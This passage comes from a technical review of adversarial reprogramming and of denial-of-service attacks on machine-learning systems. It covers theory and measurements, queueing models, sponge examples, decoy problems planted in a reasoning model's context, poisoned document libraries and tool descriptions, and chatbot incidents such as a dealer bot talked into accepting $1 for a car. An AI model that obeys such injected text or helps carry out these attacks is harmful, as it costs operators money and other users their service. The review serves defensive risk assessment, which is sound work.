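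The adversarial task is to distinguish a noisy pattern of black and white pixels, $\phi$, from its noisy negative, $-\phi$. To generate an example, one picks a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ at random, scales the pattern $y\phi$ to length $\rho$, and flips each pixel with probability $1/2 - \tau$. The task becomes harder as $\tau$ approaches 0. Englert and Lazić based the task on handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white.

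Adding a program $p$ to the input adds the fixed number $w_j^\top p$ to the input of neuron $j$, so the attacker is in effect setting a bias for every neuron. A neuron is helpful if $a_j w_j^\top \phi$ is positive, meaning it tends to push the output towards the right answer, and unhelpful if it is negative. Each kind makes up about half of the network, and without a program their effects tend to cancel. The attacker therefore gives the helpful neurons a bias of 0 and the $m$ unhelpful ones a bias of $-\sqrt{d/m}$, low enough to keep them mostly switched off. Finding a program that sets these biases means solving $k$ equations, one per neuron, for the $d$ entries of $p$. With random weights, the equations almost surely have a solution if $k \le d$, so the proof requires a network no wider than its input.

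The rest of the proof checks that the helpful neurons outweigh whatever remains. With high probability,

$$y\,\mathcal{N}(p + x) > \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}\,\left( C\tau - E - V \right).$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and the answer is correct whenever the bracket is positive. The term $C\tau$ is the signal from the helpful neurons, and $E$ is leakage from the unhelpful ones, which shrinks rapidly as $d/(\sqrt{k}\rho)$ grows. $V$ accounts for random variation in the weights and the data. One part of $V$ scales as $1/\sqrt{k}$ and the other as $1/\sqrt{d}$, and both are larger when the allowed probability of failure is smaller.

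The theorem lets the width grow in proportion to $d^{\eta_k}$, the length $\rho$ no faster than $d^{\eta_\rho}$, and the difficulty $1/\tau$ without limit but no faster than $d^{\eta_\tau}$. All three exponents lie between 0 and 1. If

$$\eta_\rho < 1 - \frac{\eta_k}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \eta_\tau < \frac{\eta_k}{2},$$

then the expected accuracy comes as close to 100 percent as desired once $d$ is large enough. For a network whose width grows like $\sqrt{d}$, for example, $\rho$ must grow more slowly than $d^{3/4}$ and the difficulty more slowly than $d^{1/4}$.

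The proof shows that a program exists for an attacker who knows the weights and the pattern $\phi$. It covers two-layer networks and two-class tasks, and it doesn't show that the usual step-by-step search would find the program.

### Untrained successes and trained failures

The theorem seems to conflict with the poor results on most of the untrained networks in 2018. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected bad scaling, and Englert and Lazić tested a specific version of that explanation. Modern image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which recentre and rescale signals using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so the software uses default values that leave the signals unchanged. Englert and Lazić passed 50 images of random noise through each network to record realistic averages, froze the network, and then searched for programs with the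 usual method.

The best results came from laying a faint digit over the whole program instead of placing it in the middle. With the digit making up about 4.6 percent of the mixture, five of six architectures reached between 88.8 and 91.8 percent accuracy, averaged over five sets of random weights. The sixth, ResNet-152V2, reached 72.0 percent. These scores are somewhat lower than those of the trained networks in 2018, but far above guessing. Because the researchers changed both the normalisation and the way of combining the pictures, we can't tell from the comparison with 2018 how much each change contributed. The new results do make the earlier failures weak evidence that an untrained network is safe.

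Englert and Lazić also proved that training can make reprogramming fail. They considered the same two-layer design, trained without limit in infinitesimally small steps on data in which examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions and examples of different classes do not. Every neuron that remains active then ends up pointing in one of two directions, $v_1$ for the positive class or $v_{-1}$ for the negative class. The attacker no longer has a varied stock of neurons to switch on and off. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between $v_1 - v_{-1}$ and the attacker's pattern $\phi$. If the label mapping pairs the classes the wrong way round for that angle, every possible program has an accuracy of at most

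$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} e^{-2d\tau^2 \cos^2 \alpha}.$$

With 784 pixels, a 30 percent chance of flipping each one ($\tau = 0.2$) and a cosine of magnitude 0.3, the limit is 50.2 percent, close to random guessing. However, the theorem assumes a mapping fixed in advance. An attacker who first compares $\phi$ with the network's two directions could reverse the mapping and avoid this limit, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack would then succeed. Englert and Lazić left the question of whether long training protects realistic networks to later experiments.

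### Gradient alignment

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, looked for an explanation in the search for the reprogramming input. They had tried to reprogram a small network trained on handwritten Chinese digits to recognize Arabic ones. They had expected this to be easier than reprogramming a photograph classifier, but the attempt failed.

For each of the attacker's $n$ images, the gradient $g_i$ lists how quickly the loss would rise if each value in the program increased. The attacker needs one program for all the images, so what matters is the average gradient $g$. For a program $\delta$ with values between −1 and 1, a straight-line approximation gives

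$$L(\delta) \approx L(0) + \delta^\top g.$$

The best choice sets every value to 1 or −1, opposite in sign to the matching entry of $g$. This lowers the loss by $\lVert g \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The drop is larger when the program has more values to adjust and when the images' gradients agree. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with the ratio

$$r = \frac{\lVert g \rVert_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert_1}.$$

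Two images with gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ have the average $(2, 0)$, so $r$ is 2/3. If their gradients were exact opposites, $r$ would be 0. In a two-class linear model, images from different classes have opposing gradients because one image's score must rise and the other's must fall. If these gradients are equally large, they cancel and the search has no direction to follow.

The researchers tested the idea on 14 combinations of network, original task and new task. Every new task had ten classes. The table shows six of the combinations, with all figures in percent.

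| Network and original training | New task | Accuracy without program | Accuracy with program | $r$ before search | $r$ after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | Chinese digits | 5.3 | 98.1 | 18.4 | 21.1 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Arabic digits | 11.6 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 9.3 | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| Small network, Arabic digits | Chinese digits | 9.5 | 45.3 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
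| Small network, Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 9.9 | 19.1 | 92.8 | 4.8 |
| EfficientNet, untrained | Arabic digits | 11.8 | 11.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Similarity between the two tasks did not help, and accuracy without a program was near chance even where the attack later succeeded. Larger programs gave higher accuracy. On AlexNet, accuracy on Arabic digits rose from 76.5 percent with the smallest of three program sizes to 90.1 percent with the largest. Across the 14 combinations, accuracy correlated very strongly with the alignment measured after the search (coefficient 0.98).

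Before the search, the correlation was not statistically significant, mainly because the two networks trained on Chinese digits had very high alignment but then failed on Arabic ones. Englert and Lazić object that the correlation after the search is unsurprising and that its use for prediction is unclear. This is a serious weakness for risk assessment, because the attacker's accuracy is already known by the time the useful alignment measurement can be made.

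Zheng and colleagues also drew the rougher conclusion from their table that reprogramming works best on a large network trained on large and varied data when the new task is simple. The trained networks in the table fit this pattern. The last row is now a less reliable guide, because a year later Englert and Lazić set the normalisation layers of an untrained EfficientNet and it reached 91.8 percent on the same digits.

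### Bounds on the attacker's error

Pin-Yu Chen's survey *Model Reprogramming* (2022) describes an upper bound on a reprogrammed model's error that Yang, Tsai and Chen proved in 2021. Under mild assumptions, including a one-to-one label mapping, the error on the new task is at most the model's error on its original task plus a distance. The distance is between the model's representations of the original data and of the attacker's data after the program transforms it. A better original model or a closer match lowers the bound. But a high bound doesn't mean that the attack will fail, and the distance, like gradient alignment, depends on a program that the attacker has already found.

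Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, call that bound too rough to explain the mechanism. They use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of very wide networks. It gives a matrix with one entry for each pair of the attacker's $N$ training examples, which measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two respond to small changes in the attacker's settings. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, $Y$ the list of correct answers and $\sigma$ a constant that restrains the fit, then

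$$\text{training error} \le \frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\sigma + \lambda_{\min}} \lVert Y \rVert_2^2.$$

A small eigenvalue means that the attacker can hardly adjust some answers without disturbing others. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 9$, the squared error is at most a tenth of that of a model that always outputs zero. Chung and colleagues use the eigenvalues to explain why more effective original models tend to reprogram better. Their account assumes a very wide network, and the error bound covers only the examples used to build the program.

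The newest analysis concerns attackers who see only labels. Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, separate the error that comes from having too few examples from the error that would remain with unlimited data. The second part is exactly

$$\inf_g \left\{ [R_{\text{all}}(g) - R^*] + [R_{\mathcal{H}}(g) - R_{\text{all}}(g)] \right\},$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest error that any method could achieve, $R_{\text{all}}(g)$ is the lowest with input transformation $g$ and any label mapping, and $R_{\mathcal{H}}(g)$ is the lowest with the mappings the attacker allows. The first bracket is information lost inside the model. If a classifier returns "ostrich" for both 3s and 8s, no table can tell them apart. The second is the cost of too rigid a table, for instance one that gives each digit a single label when the classifier spreads the 3s over two.

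For a program of $p$ adjustable numbers and a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers, the number of examples that guarantees an error within $\varepsilon$ of the best program's grows roughly as

$$\frac{p(L+1) + d_{\mathcal{H}}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ measures the flexibility of the label mapping. This is a worst-case guarantee and a loose one. The 2018 digit program had 265,851 adjustable numbers and the standard digit collection has 60,000 training images, so the guaranteed margin would be more than 100 percentage points, which is no guarantee at all. Linear models need fewer examples by this formula, but that only means the attacker soon finds the best available program, which may still be useless.

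Ye and colleagues tested their account on classifiers trained on upright digits. The new task was to say whether a digit turned by 90 degrees was odd or even. An attacker who could both rotate the picture and relabel the answers freely had an error of less than 1 percent with 50 examples. With either ability restricted, the error stayed above 33 percent even with 3,200 examples. Untrained networks stayed near chance, with errors of 43.6 and 50.8 percent. The result for untrained networks doesn't contradict Englert and Lazić, because the attacker could choose only among four rotations, and a program with many thousands of free values has far more control over a random network.

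### Judging a particular model

A risk assessor can rule out strict reprogramming for a model that is linear from its raw input to its scores, except for tasks its weights already separate. This doesn't apply to a neural network in which only the final layer is linear. If a large nonlinear network accepts inputs with many freely adjustable values, it is sensible to assume that someone with the weights could reprogram it for a simple task, even one unrelated to its original purpose. Small networks trained on narrow data have resisted some attempts, but few tests have been done, and the theorem on long training covers a much simpler design than most deployed models.

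None of the theories lets an assessor calculate a score from the model alone that shows it is safe, because the useful quantities depend on the attacker's task and often on the finished program. Trying the attack is more informative and takes fairly little computing. Englert and Lazić needed 30 to 90 minutes per program on a desktop computer with two graphics cards. A failed attempt is still weak evidence of safety, as the history of untrained networks shows.

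These results all concern the accuracy of answers to the attacker's own queries while the weights stay fixed, so they don't bear on availability. The formulas have no terms for other users' queries, the rate at which queries arrive or the capacity of the service. An untrained network doesn't even have an original task for users to lose. The number of training examples affects how many queries a black-box attacker sends while building the program, but the bounds are too loose to predict that traffic.

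## How repurposed or hostile inputs cause loss of service: analysis and measurements

Reprogramming doesn't change a fixed classifier's answers to its other customers, so it can harm them only through the system around the model. This could plausibly happen in five ways, each of which needs a condition that reprogramming doesn't create by itself.

| Route | Condition | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
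| Shared capacity or budget | Hostile queries use computing time or money that other users need | Capacity |
| Shared input | The attacker's pattern appears in an input that other people rely on | Function |
| Stored state | The system saves the attacker's text and uses it again in other people's sessions | Function or capacity |
| Protective shutdown | A safeguard acts on the model's output without an independent check | The whole system |
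| Operator's decision | The operator discovers the misuse and does not, or cannot, block it alone | The whole system |

Researchers have measured many slowdowns caused by hostile inputs, but almost always with attacks other than reprogramming. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* and complain that most studies measure only the extra work the model does, even though the surrounding system determines whether that work leads to a failure.

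### Repurposed queries in a shared queue

Suppose that a photo-labelling service can handle 100 requests a second and its customers send 70. Write $\mu$ for the capacity and $\lambda$ for the rate at which requests arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time that a request spends in the system, including its processing, is

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

At 70 requests a second, this is 1/30 of a second, or 33 milliseconds. Processing takes 10 of those milliseconds. An attacker adds requests that carry an adversarial program. Each of these requests needs as much computation as an ordinary photograph.

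| Repurposed requests per second | Average time | Time exceeded by 1 request in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 ms | 154 ms |
| 10 | 50 ms | 230 ms |
| 20 | 100 ms | 461 ms |
| 25 | 200 ms | 921 ms |
| 29 | 1,000 ms | 4,605 ms |
| 30 | no steady state | no steady state |

The first ten hostile requests a second add 17 milliseconds to the average delay, while the last few before full capacity add most of a second. At 30 hostile requests a second, arrivals equal capacity and the average delay never reaches a steady value. At 40, the queue grows by about ten requests a second, so a customer who arrives after ten minutes finds about 6,000 requests ahead and waits a minute.

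The formula assumes a single server that takes requests in order of arrival. It also assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, processing times vary randomly around 10 milliseconds, the queue has unlimited room, and nobody gives up. A classifier that does the same arithmetic on every picture has nearly constant processing times, which halves the time requests spend in the queue. The average response time with 25 hostile requests would then be 105 milliseconds instead of 200. Bursts of traffic would make the delays longer. A service that uses many servers or processes pictures in batches would need a different formula, but delays would still rise steeply near full capacity.

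This route therefore works only if the service already has little spare capacity or the attacker sends a great many queries. At 25 queries a second, the largest of Tsai and colleagues' runs on Clarifai would have lasted less than 18 minutes. Keeping up that rate for a day takes 2.16 million queries, which would cost about $2,160 at the price Clarifai charged the researchers.

An attacker who steals computing time also has a reason to stay well below the limit, because the stolen answers wait in the same queue as everyone else's. Someone who wants an outage has no use for an adversarial program, since meaningless pictures would load the server just as heavily. Reprogramming can give an attacker a reason to send many queries, but it does not increase the load from each one.

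In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied a system close to full capacity. A small model on the user's device classified each picture in 1.3 milliseconds and passed uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud, which took 27.4 milliseconds. The researchers altered pictures slightly to make the small model unsure of them. The share sent to the cloud rose from 46.3 to 99.9 percent, which multiplied demand on the cloud model per picture by 2.16 with no increase in the number of pictures submitted.

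They then modelled the shared queue, using processing times measured on a data-centre graphics processor. Users sent 50 pictures a second in total, and the cloud model could process about 36.5. If a fraction $\varphi$ of the pictures comes from the attacker, and all of those go to the cloud, the cloud receives

$$\lambda_c = 50\left[0.46(1 - \varphi) + \varphi\right]$$

pictures a second and reaches its capacity when $\varphi$ is about 0.5. In the main case, the delay exceeded by 1 percent of ordinary users' requests became 10.46 times as long. The survey, which has the same lead author, gives a range of 2.26 to 12.8 times for four patterns of arrivals. The modelled queue had limited room, so an overload also led to rejected requests.

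This attack is a form of evasion, because the attacker wants the small model to be unsure and has no new task for it. A program trained to get useful answers from the small model would probably make the model more confident, because that training favours high confidence in the chosen label.

### When delay turns into cost

Providers often give each account a quota. With a limit of five requests a second, one attacker in the queue example raises the average time only from 33 to 40 milliseconds, though six such accounts again reach full capacity. A quota can also turn a harmless load into an outage. If a public website sends all its visitors' pictures through one account, an attacker who visits the site can use up the monthly quota for everyone, and the provider then refuses all the site's requests until the next month.

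Many cloud services automatically start more servers when traffic increases. To keep the average response time at 33 milliseconds, the gap between $\mu$ and $\lambda$ has to stay at 30 requests a second, so 25 hostile requests a second require a capacity of 125 instead of 100. If cost is proportional to capacity, the bill rises by 25 percent and customers notice nothing. An operator whose monthly budget covered exactly 30 days at the old capacity would spend it in 24. The service would then stop if the operator had set a spending cap; otherwise it would keep running and the operator would pay the extra cost.

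An attacker who pays the normal price for queries, as Tsai and colleagues did, may cover the cost of the extra servers, but if the attacker uses a free service or a stolen account, someone else pays. Extra servers also take time to start, and their number is limited, so a sudden burst of queries can still cause delays.

Limits inside a system can similarly replace delay with lost data. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes AESOP, an attack on chains of models in which each model's output determines how much work the next one receives. The tested defences grouped inputs into batches, limited the length of the queue and filtered out results with low confidence. Under attack, the operator had to either let throughput fall from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs a second or lose 96.7 percent of the data.

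### Inputs that take unusually long to process

Many models do more work on some inputs than on others of the same size, so an attacker may need far fewer requests than the queue example suggests. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine learning part of a system. They searched for short texts that made language models use as much time or energy as possible. A translation model produces its output one token at a time, so a text that leads to a very long translation takes a lot of computation. Strange spellings also take more computation than familiar words because the model splits them into more tokens.

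On one English-to-German model, these "sponge" texts used 28 times as much energy as natural text of the same size and took 24 times as long on a graphics processor. On a test in which the model only had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, the longest sponge texts used about twice the energy and took 27 percent longer. Random strings often used more energy than natural text too. On a test of language understanding, they used 13.5 times as much, compared with 26.6 times for the sponge texts.

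The researchers also tried the attack on Microsoft's Azure translator, with texts of 50 characters. Ordinary text took about 1 millisecond on average, while the slowest sponge text took about 6 seconds, 6,000 times as long. They paid for around 200,000 queries, sent them one at a time during the night to limit disruption, and reported their findings to Microsoft. They measured delays only to their own requests, so the experiment doesn't show that other customers had to wait.

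Slow requests can do disproportionate harm in a shared queue. For a single server with random arrivals, the average wait before processing is

$$W = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\, \overline{S_i^2}}{2(1 - \rho)},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the arrival rate of each kind of request, $\overline{S_i^2}$ is the average square of its processing time, and $\rho$ is the fraction of time the server is busy. Suppose an attacker sends the photo-labelling service an average of one six-second request a minute, in addition to the 70 ordinary requests a second. The server is then busy 80 percent of the time instead of 70, but the average wait rises from 23 milliseconds to about 1.5 seconds, because hundreds of customers arrive while the slow request is running. A large provider has many servers, so a single slow request would hold up only a small share of its customers.

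Sponge examples share an effect with reprogramming, but the sponge attacker doesn't care what the translation says. Sponge examples also have little effect on the image classifiers that reprogramming usually targets. Gu and colleagues cite a later study that found they raised energy use on such classifiers by at most about 3 percent and that could not reproduce the original results.

The attack in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs (2026)* is closer in form to an adversarial program, because one version applies a single fixed pattern to every input. It targets spiking neural networks, which pass information in brief pulses and use less energy when they send fewer pulses. According to the survey, the fixed pattern increased the number of operations by only 9 to 24 percent, while patterns made for individual inputs multiplied it by 1.5 to 2.6. A fixed pattern can increase the load on some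 models, but the attacker must design it to do so.

### Overloading an object detector through a camera

An object detector can take longer on some pictures than on others even if its neural network always does the same arithmetic. The network proposes many boxes that may contain objects, and non-maximum suppression then compares the boxes and removes duplicates. The time this takes grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. An attacker can slow this step by adding a pattern to the picture that produces thousands of phantom objects. Unlike a reprogramming attacker's private queries, a pattern placed in view of a camera affects everyone who relies on that camera.

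The whole system usually slows down much less than the number of boxes increases. In Groundswell, an attack described by Gu and colleagues, the number of boxes rose from 101 to about 19,000, but the total time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. This exceeded the 30 milliseconds that Groundswell's designers had allowed for automated driving. The detector also found only 18 percent of the objects it had previously found, so it would have been nearly useless even at full speed. A less conspicuous version of the attack preserved 64 percent of the detections and took 24 milliseconds, within the limit.

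The survey gives a simple formula for this difference. If a stage normally takes a fraction $f$ of the total time and the attack makes that stage $A$ times slower, the whole system becomes

$$1 + f(A - 1)$$

times slower, provided that the stages run one after another. For a system that normally takes 20 milliseconds and must finish in 33, a stage with a 6 percent share has to become nearly 12 times slower before the system misses its deadline.

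The SlowTrack attack targets the next stage, the tracker, which follows objects from one frame to the next. It made tracking 453.8 times slower on average and the whole camera system 28.4 times slower, which is consistent with the tracker normally taking about 6 percent of the processing time. In a driving simulator, vehicles crashed in about 95 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent under earlier attacks. Because false objects stay in the tracker's memory for a while, work can also build up over several frames. In a separate test on a small onboard computer, the tracker's list grew from about 20 objects to 1,678, and its accuracy score fell from 57.19 to 1.08.

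The survey also describes an independent evaluation by Monteuuis and colleagues that casts doubt on how practical the older attacks are. They retested four attacks on 15 models from the widely used YOLO family of detectors. The attacks did not carry over to other versions or sizes of model, so an attacker would need to know exactly which one the operator uses. They also timed the suppression step with artificial sets of boxes. On a graphics processor, the step stayed within a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds for any number of boxes the detectors could produce. On an ordinary processor, it could take 2 seconds for YOLOv5, which allows up to 25,000 boxes, but stayed below half a second for YOLOv8, which allows up to 8,000.

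Some newer detectors have no suppression step, but the trackers behind them are still vulnerable. The TrackFlood attack barely changed the speed of such detectors but flooded the tracker. With faint changes to the picture, a system with one common tracker became 1.09 to 1.47 times slower but still met every 33-millisecond deadline. With changes four times as strong, a system with a different tracker became 13.54 times slower and missed every deadline.

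Most of these results come from altered image files, but SlowPerception used a projector to put its pattern into a real scene. The survey reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds and collisions in 97 percent of simulated drives. This makes delay attacks through a shared camera credible.

Overload attacks are not reprogramming, because the attacker doesn't want the detector to perform a new task. An adversarial program placed in view of a camera that others rely on might still deprive them of service, since the detector's labels would serve the attacker's task instead of describing the scene. The published reprogramming experiments provide little evidence of how likely this is, because the attackers controlled nearly every pixel exactly. A printed or projected program would look different to the camera whenever the distance, angle or light changed. An attacker who only wanted to disable the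 camera wouldn't need such a program, because they could cover the lens.

### Decoy problems for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each token of this reasoning requires another round of computation. OverThink, an attack from 2025, places decoy problems in public text that an application gives its model along with a user's question. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that general decoys made the reasoning up to 46 times as long, and context-specific decoys up to 7.8 times as long. The model still answered the user's question correctly, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the attack.

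OverThink is more like reprogramming than the other slowdown attacks are. It changes only the model's input, not its weights, to make the model work on a problem the attacker chose. It differs from reprogramming in that the attacker never collects the solution, and solving problems is already one of a general-purpose model's intended uses. The extra work also happens during a legitimate user's request, so that user waits longer and the application's owner pays for it.

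In another attack, *ReasoningBomb* (2026), the attacker directly sends a prompt that makes the model produce a long output. The survey gives an average output of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as for ordinary queries. If the work per request is proportional to the number of tokens, about five such prompts a second would use up the spare capacity in the queue example, compared with 30 ordinary requests a second. The reported ratio of 286.7 for this attack compares the output's length with that of the attacker's short prompt, so it doesn't measure a slowdown relative to normal use.

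An attack called Fill and Squeeze delayed other users' answers by putting pressure on the memory that holds a server's active conversations and on the software that decides which request to process next. The first token of an answer took 20 to 280 times as long to appear. Longer outputs alone had less effect in the configurations tested, so an operator who limits only the length of each answer could still have an overloaded server.

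### Instructions that stay in the system

Some systems keep a memory or a document library and add stored text to later queries. The answer is then $f(x, m)$, where $x$ is the user's query and $m$ is the stored text. An attacker who can change $m$ can affect other people's sessions without changing the model's weights.

For hostile text to affect other users, the system must accept it, retrieve it for them and let it influence what the model does. A memory that is separate for each customer returns the attacker's instructions only to the attacker, but a document library shared by a whole company might return them to other users.

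Gu and colleagues describe two measured attacks of this kind. RA-ICA adds documents to a library that a language model searches before it answers. Token use rose by a factor of up to 13.1, and the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time without damaging the answers. In practice, it works only if the documents get into the library and rank highly enough in the search. Beyond Max Tokens changes the descriptions of software tools a model can call. Models that read these descriptions made long chains of calls, sometimes using more than 60,000 tokens. The cost of a query rose by a factor of up to 658, although the model still completed the user's task.

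Both experiments measured a loss of capacity. The stored text would cause a loss of function only if it diverted the model from its users' work completely. Elsayed and colleagues mentioned the possibility of turning AI assistants into spies or spam bots, and suggested that networks with memory might be open to reprogramming for nearly arbitrary tasks, but they tested neither idea. Stored instructions to a language assistant would be written in plain words, so they would count as reprogramming only in a broad sense.

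### Safeguards that stop the service

Some systems refuse requests or shut down when a model's output suggests danger. An attacker can deliberately trigger this safeguard if it relies on that output alone. A strict reprogramming attack could trigger it by accident if the model's labels include warnings, as the Clarifai filters' labels did.

Suppose an operator receives 70 uploads a second, normally sees 1 percent of them flagged, and has set the system to suspend all uploads if the flag rate passes 10 percent. An attacker adds 25 repurposed requests a second, and the system happens to flag half of them. The flag rate rises to about 14 percent and uploads stop for everyone, although the server still has spare capacity. The suspension rule is invented, and an operator could avoid the problem by counting flags separately for each account.

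Experiments on robots show that hostile inputs can cause this kind of stop. In the Semantic-DoS attack, described in the survey by Gu and colleagues, a robot received short phrases that sounded like safety warnings through its audio channel and made a protective stop in up to 98.3 percent of cases. In another attack, FreezeVLA, a single altered image made robot-control models ignore later instructions 76.2 percent of the time on average. Neither attack gave the model a new task or needed to slow its calculations.

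Attackers can also block service by slowing down a guardrail, a separate model that many language applications use to screen requests. In an attack named From Shield to Target, hostile text made the guardrail reason at length, which multiplied its token use by 13 to 63 and its delay by up to 148. One hostile document could delay other AI agents that shared the guardrail. The main model could then be idle while legitimate requests waited to be screened.

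Defences against overload can also turn away legitimate users. In tests of a defence against GateDrain, the attacker spread a flood of requests over many accounts. Capping the total number of requests from users who had not logged in cut the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system then rejected 52.1 percent of legitimate cloud requests from these users, up from 2.8 percent. They still got answers from the small model on their own device, so they lost accuracy but not the whole service. Without that fallback, more than half of their legitimate cloud requests would have gone unanswered.

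### Withdrawal by the operator

An operator may also decide to switch the system off, and an attack that leads to this decision can require very little computing. Elsayed and colleagues considered it a major danger that someone might use a provider's model for a task that violates the provider's code of ethics. A few hundred queries could be enough for such misuse.

The operator usually doesn't need to withdraw the whole service, since blocking the attacker's account is enough to stop strict reprogramming. Withdrawal makes more sense if the operator can't tell hostile queries from ordinary ones, for example because the programs are hidden in normal-looking photographs, or if a wrong output could injure someone during the investigation.

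Withdrawing a service can harm users far more than the attack that led to it. Shutting down the photo-labelling service for three hours turns away 756,000 legitimate requests, whereas 25 repurposed requests a second would have delayed them by an average of 167 milliseconds. How often operators withdraw a service depends on their rules, their legal duties and how much they know at the time, so the evidence has to come from incidents in deployed systems rather than laboratory tests of models.

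## Reports from deployed systems

Several companies have switched off all or part of a chatbot after users got it to act outside its intended role. These cases show that misuse can lead a company to withdraw a model, but none involved a learned adversarial program. A search for relevant reports found no confirmed case of such a program disabling a deployed classifier. The search included the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI; case studies in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US research organisation MITRE; and news coverage up to October 2026. It did not cover every entry.

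| Case | Did inputs alone give the model a new task? | What legitimate users lost | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet dealer's chatbot, 2023 | Yes, in plain words | The chatbot on at least one dealer's site | The software vendor shut it down |
| DPD's support chatbot, 2024 | Partly, but DPD blamed a software update | The AI part of the chat | DPD disabled that part |
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | No, users changed what it learned or stored | The whole chatbot | Microsoft took it offline |
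| Chipotle's Pepper, 2026 | Yes, in plain words | No reported loss | Chipotle blocked the outside software |
| Azure OpenAI accounts, 2024 | No, intruders used stolen keys | No reported outage | Microsoft sued |

### A car dealer's sales assistant

In December 2023, Chris White, a software engineer in California, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville when he noticed that its chat window was "powered by ChatGPT". According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), he asked it for a Python script to see how general it was, and it wrote one. He posted screenshots, someone else copied them to X, and many visitors came to try the chatbot. One of them got code for the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

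White and the others reprogrammed a sales assistant in the broad sense, because they gave it a new task through its inputs alone. They used ordinary English, without a learned program or a label mapping. The most famous exchange is closer to evasion. Chris Bakke, a developer, told the chatbot to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer, and then got it to accept $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe. VentureBeat's *A Chevy for $1?* gives the car's normal starting price as $58,195. Talking to shoppers about cars was already the chatbot's job, so Bakke got a bad answer on the original task.

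Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, learned of the prank from an automated alert about unusual traffic on a client's website and, moments later, from a tweet an employee shared. The company then shut the chatbot down on that dealer's site. Several hundred dealers were using Fullpath's chatbots, and reports differ on how far the shutdown spread. VentureBeat wrote that affected dealerships had started to disable theirs. In The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, a reporter tried to buy a car for $1 from another dealer's chatbot, which was still running and refused.

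Shoppers in Watsonville lost the service because it was withdrawn, although nobody reported for how long. None of these accounts mentions slow replies or an exhausted budget. Fullpath counted about 3,000 attempts over the weekend, or roughly one a minute, on a product that it said served tens of thousands of shoppers a day. Some visitors kept trying for hours, so an attempt may have taken many messages, but this doesn't look like an overload. White's single request for a script would probably have gone unnoticed if he hadn't shared it.

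Fullpath's statements about the weekend conflict. In the first, which The Autopian printed, the company claimed that more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chatbot had all failed. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Fullpath's chief executive, Horwitz (2023), wrote that there were hundreds of hacking attempts, which all failed, and 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things, of which 99 percent failed and about 30 therefore succeeded. The company had a commercial reason to give a reassuring number, but Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused. Fullpath released an update that identifies and bans users who make such attempts, a much narrower measure than switching the chatbot off.

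### DPD and Tay

A month later, the parcel company DPD disabled part of its support chatbot after it swore at a customer. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* describes how the customer, Ashley Beauchamp, also persuaded it to recommend other delivery firms and write a haiku about how bad DPD was. Writing poetry is not part of parcel support, so his requests gave the chatbot a small new task. DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and said that the AI had worked successfully for years. Both the update and Beauchamp's requests could have played a part, because the update might have removed restrictions that used to block such requests, but DPD didn't specify in its statement what the update changed.

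Customers could still reach DPD's staff by telephone or WhatsApp, so they lost only one way of getting help. The loss may have been small, because Beauchamp, who was trying to trace a missing parcel, had found the chatbot "utterly useless at answering any queries". His requests for poems can't explain that failure.

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, and withdrew it within 24 hours because it was posting abusive messages. The Adversarial Threat Matrix's *Case Studies Page*, part of an early version of ATLAS, classifies the incident as poisoning. According to the page, Tay was trained on its conversations with Twitter users, and a group of users coordinated to fill those conversations with offensive material, which then affected what Tay wrote to everyone else.

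The technical details are less certain than the classification suggests. Microsoft advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, but NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) describes a chatbot that watched what people said online and repeated it. Microsoft declined to give NPR details of the algorithm. If Tay stored phrases and reused them, its weights need not have changed. Either way, the hostile text remained after the conversation it arrived in, so Microsoft couldn't solve the problem just by blocking the people who sent it.

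### A restaurant chatbot as a free coding assistant

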